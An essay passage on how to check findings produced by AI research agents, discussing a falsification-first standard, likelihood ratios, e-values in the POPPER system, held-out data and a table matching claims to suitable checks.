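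Fa and Culjak propose a "falsification-first standard" for claims that rest on an agent's analysis rather than an experiment. Authors would have to publish each claim with their best attempt to refute it. An agent would look for other explanations, such as a biased sample or an arbitrary choice of method, and run the checks most likely to expose them. Journals would require a runnable analysis package, and reviewers could use their own agents to try to refute the main result.

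To check the tutoring finding, an agent could add the dropouts back into the analysis. It could also test whether tutoring in mathematics appears to improve handwriting, which it shouldn't. If handwriting does appear to improve, the tutored pupils were probably improving for some other reason.

Their argument that such checks now take little effort is persuasive up to a point. Researchers used to skip them because they took time that could go into writing the next paper. If producing an analysis with an agent takes almost no time or money, so does attempting a refutation, and authors have little excuse for leaving it out.

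But the number of attempts to refute a claim doesn't measure how severe they were. Suppose a true claim survives a certain check 95% of the time and a false one 50% of the time. Surviving one check then has a likelihood ratio of 1.9, and surviving three such checks has a ratio of 6.9 if they are independent. If false claims survive 90% of the time, even twenty independent checks give a ratio of only about 3. Authors who want their claim to survive have an incentive to choose easy checks, which is an argument for letting reviewers choose them.

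Trying to refute claims also produces false alarms. If a sound claim has a 5% chance of failing each of twenty independent checks, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one. Someone then has to spend time deciding whether the failure matters. It would help to write down, before each check, what result would count against the claim.

POPPER, a system Huang and colleagues published in 2025, addresses part of this problem. It has agents design a series of tests and turns each result into an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 if there is no effect. E-values can be multiplied as the tests go on. If the system accepts a hypothesis only when the product reaches 20, it will accept at most 5% of hypotheses for which there is no effect, however many tests it runs. Fa and Culjak report that POPPER performed about as well as bioinformaticians with doctorates, in much less time. But all its tests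 use existing databases, and the 5% limit doesn't hold if a test doesn't measure what the hypothesis is about.

Fa and Culjak suggest using the same agent as analyst and critic, but a different model or a statistician would be less likely to miss what the analyst missed.

### What new pupils add

Even a thorough critic still works with the same pupils' scores, which may show a benefit by chance. Scores from new pupils provide an independent test. Suppose tutoring does nothing and the agent fits forty regressions, each with an independent 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit. There is a 64% chance that at least one will show a benefit. Rerunning that regression's script on the original data will give the same result whether or not tutoring works, so the rerun has a likelihood ratio of 1. On new pupils, the script has only a 2.5% chance of showing a benefit again if tutoring does nothing.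 If the new study would detect a real effect 80% of the time, a significant benefit has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.025 = 32, which raises the probability that tutoring works from 0.30 to 0.93.

This works only if the laboratory finalizes the script before the new scores arrive. If the agent can choose among forty regressions again, the 64% applies again. New data also ensure that the agent isn't recalling published results, since no model can have read the results of a test that pupils haven't taken yet.

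The planet search in *Infinity Machine* kept later observations where no agent could read them, so that they could be used to check what the agents found. Agents searched the brightness records of about 17,000 stars for the regular dips that a planet causes when it passes in front of its star. One candidate's timing, fitted to two observing periods, correctly predicted dips in two later periods that were not used to choose it. The probability of this happening by chance was about 0.002. The operator still calls it a candidate, because a pair of stars eclipsing each other could also cause regular dips.

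Collecting more data of the same kind can't resolve that last doubt. If families choose tutoring, the resulting bias will recur with next year's pupils unless the schools assign places by lottery. Fa and Culjak stress experiments for this reason, and want researchers to treat an agent's empirical results as hypotheses until an experiment confirms them. That standard is about right for a causal claim such as the one about tutoring, but it seems too strict for astronomy, where nobody can intervene but researchers can still test predictions against observations.

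Fa and Culjak expect the problem to fade as agents gain control of automated laboratories. More experiments would help, but in the A-Lab case robots ran the experiments, and the dispute was about how software had interpreted the results.

Collecting new data is usually the slowest and most expensive check, and collecting it from a new group of pupils could take a school year. It therefore makes sense to try to refute claims with faster, less expensive checks first, and to collect new data only for the claims that pass.

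| Claim | Suitable check | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| This script produces 0.42 | Replay the script on the saved data | Whether the analysis is sound |
| This agent usually concludes that tutoring works | A fixed number of fresh-seed reruns, all reported | Whether the conclusion is right |
| This theorem is true | A proof checker, and a person who reads the formal statement | Why it is true, if nobody can follow the proof |
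| An object with these properties exists | A verifier that has passed its own tests | Whether a better object exists |
| A past computation produced these numbers | Recompute them with new code | Why people ran the computation |
| A sound analysis of these data supports the hypothesis | Blind re-derivation, other defensible analyses and attempts at refutation | Luck and errors in the data |
| The pattern holds for other pupils | The same script, fixed in advance, on new pupils | Whether tutoring is the cause |
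| Tutoring raises scores | New pupils, with places assigned by lottery | Whether it works in other kinds of school |
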